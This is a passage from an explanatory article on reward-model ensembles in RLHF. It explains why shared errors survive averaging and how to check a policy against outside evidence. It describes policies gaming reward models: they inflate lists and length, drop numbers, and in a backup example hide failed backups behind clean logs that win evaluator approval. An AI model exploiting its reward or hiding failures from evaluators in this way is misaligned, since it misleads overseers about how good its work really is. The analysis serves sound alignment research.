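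But the reward models also shared mistakes. About 8% of answers in the helpfulness data were lists. After training, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists, both with the averaged reward and with three of the five individual reward models. Summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. The reward models had all extended a weak pattern in the data far beyond the examples that supported it, so checking whether they agreed did not reveal the mistakes.

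*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also found that identically trained reward models disagreed on the same pairs, in four categories of a public benchmark. Its ten models shared one language model and differed only in a final layer, each with about 2,000 weights. They could weigh an answer's features differently but all extracted the same features, so the test probably missed some of the ambiguity.

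More recent theory explains why agreement between models is weak evidence. Afrin and Shihab write each score as true quality plus an error. If we raise the true quality of one answer by 3 and lower every model's error on it by 3, all the scores stay the same, and so does the disagreement between models. No calculation based only on the scores can therefore detect an error that all the models share. For training, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as a developer adds more models, the trained policy approaches the one their average reward would produce, and that average includes any bias the models share. Taking the lowest score instead of the average doesn't help if every model overrates the same output.

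In the backup example, reward models given only logs would all score a hidden failure as highly as a working backup, regardless of their seeds.

Models given what happened and the correct belief matrix could still agree on a wrong answer. Let w and h again be the values of a working backup and a hidden failure, with a visible failure fixed at 0. The labels establish only that 0.9w + 0.1h = 0.5, and gradient descent moves the starting values just far enough to satisfy this equation. If w and h start close to zero, every model ends up with w near 0.55 and h near 0.06, when the true values are 1 and −4. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the models' estimates of h will also vary by about 0.1. If the starting values varied 100 times as much, the models would disagree 100 times as much, even with the same labels. Young proves that for linear models in general, when the data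 leave some directions undetermined, disagreement reflects the random starting weights rather than how much is unknown.

Disagreement between reward models is more informative than agreement, but it doesn't show that the target is unidentifiable. The models may have been trained on too few preference pairs, in which case more labels of the same kind would make them agree.

### Checking against something outside the ensemble

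Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as an exact test of whether an answer is correct. Afrin and Shihab used school mathematics problems to measure how well five reward models worked together. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and a program standing in for the developer picked the answer with the highest average score. The chosen answer was correct for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Averaging five models instead of using one raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, but it considerably reduced how much the scores exaggerated the quality of the chosen answers. In a separate test, averaging four models reduced error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would.

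Another reward model isn't necessarily a good outside check. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The researchers also tried to turn the exact answers into a guaranteed limit on regret. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

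### When is limited optimisation enough?

Developers have good reasons to use imperfect reward models. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, another judge usually preferred summaries produced with even a single reward model to the starting model's. Best-of-N sampling often improves true performance when N is moderate, and Sriraman and Block's result helps explain why such a simple method does well. On this view, a reward model only has to be roughly right for as long as the developer optimizes against it, and nobody needs to identify the true reward completely.

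Lang and colleagues caution against applying RLHF blindly when evaluators see only part of what happened, though they don't deny that it can work. Their caution matters for deciding when to stop. A developer can plot accuracy against N for mathematics problems and stop at the peak, but for backup logs the only curve available is evaluators' approval. In the table above, the share of clean logs rises from 90% to almost 100% as the penalty weakens, so approval keeps improving while the true value falls from 0.40 to −4. A developer could find the turning point by opening a random sample of backup files at each stage of training.
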